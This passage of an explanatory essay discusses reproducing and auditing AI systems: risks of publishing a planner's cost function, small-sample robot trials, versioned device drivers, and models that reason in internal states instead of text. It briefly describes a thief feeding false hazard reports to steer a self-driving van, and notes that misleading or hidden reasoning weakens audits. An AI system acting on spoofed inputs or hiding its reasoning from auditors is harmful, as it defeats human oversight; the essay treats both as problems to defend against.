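Publishing only the cost function of a closed system would usually add less risk than publishing more of the system, though people could still try to exploit it. For example, a thief who knew how a self-driving van weighed risk might report false hazards to send it down a quiet road. The developer could reduce this danger by checking hazard reports before the planner used them.

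### Robots

A robot's behaviour also depends on its body and surroundings. Zhu and Cai list difficulties including sensing errors, imprecise movements, wear and consequences that people can't always undo. Unlike a practice website, which a tester can reset in seconds, a broken glass or a worn gripper can't be restored.

Someone replicating a robot's score needs the weights and control software, the same model of robot, its calibration, the objects, the lighting and the rules for when a person may help. Physical trials are slow, so samples tend to be small. If one laboratory's robot picks up a cup in 45 of 50 attempts and another's in 40 of 50, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14. The difference could be due to chance, and so few trials could also fail to detect a small real effect, such as that of a slightly worn gripper.

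Developers can publish a simulator, but success in simulation doesn't show that the real robot works. Shared test sites, where several groups run their software on the same robot, would remove some of the differences between laboratories. Zhu and Cai consider a controlled physical experiment good evidence that a robot can do a task with the equipment described. They warn that such an experiment may reveal little about rare accidents, or about how the robot performs with other equipment or over long periods without supervision.

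The software that connects a model to a machine may become another component to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common layer of drivers that could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. If laboratories adopt it, a changed driver could alter a robot's movements even if the model stayed the same, so testers would have to record the driver's version too.

### Reasoning without readable text

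Some research models do part of their reasoning without producing text, by feeding internal states, which are long lists of numbers, back into the model. Reasoning traces can already be misleading, and the traces from these models would also leave out part of the reasoning.

To re-run such a model, a tester would need its weights and software, as with any other model. To audit a particular run, she would also need the internal states from that run. If each state had 8,000 numbers stored at 16 bits, 1,000 steps would take up 16 megabytes, compared with about four kilobytes for 1,000 tokens of text. That is a manageable amount to store, but she would need the exact weights and reliable probes to interpret the states.

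Black-box audits would probably get worse, because they seem to work best when a model's written reasoning reveals the problem. A developer could train a second model to translate the first model's internal states into words, but outsiders would need access to those states to check the translation.
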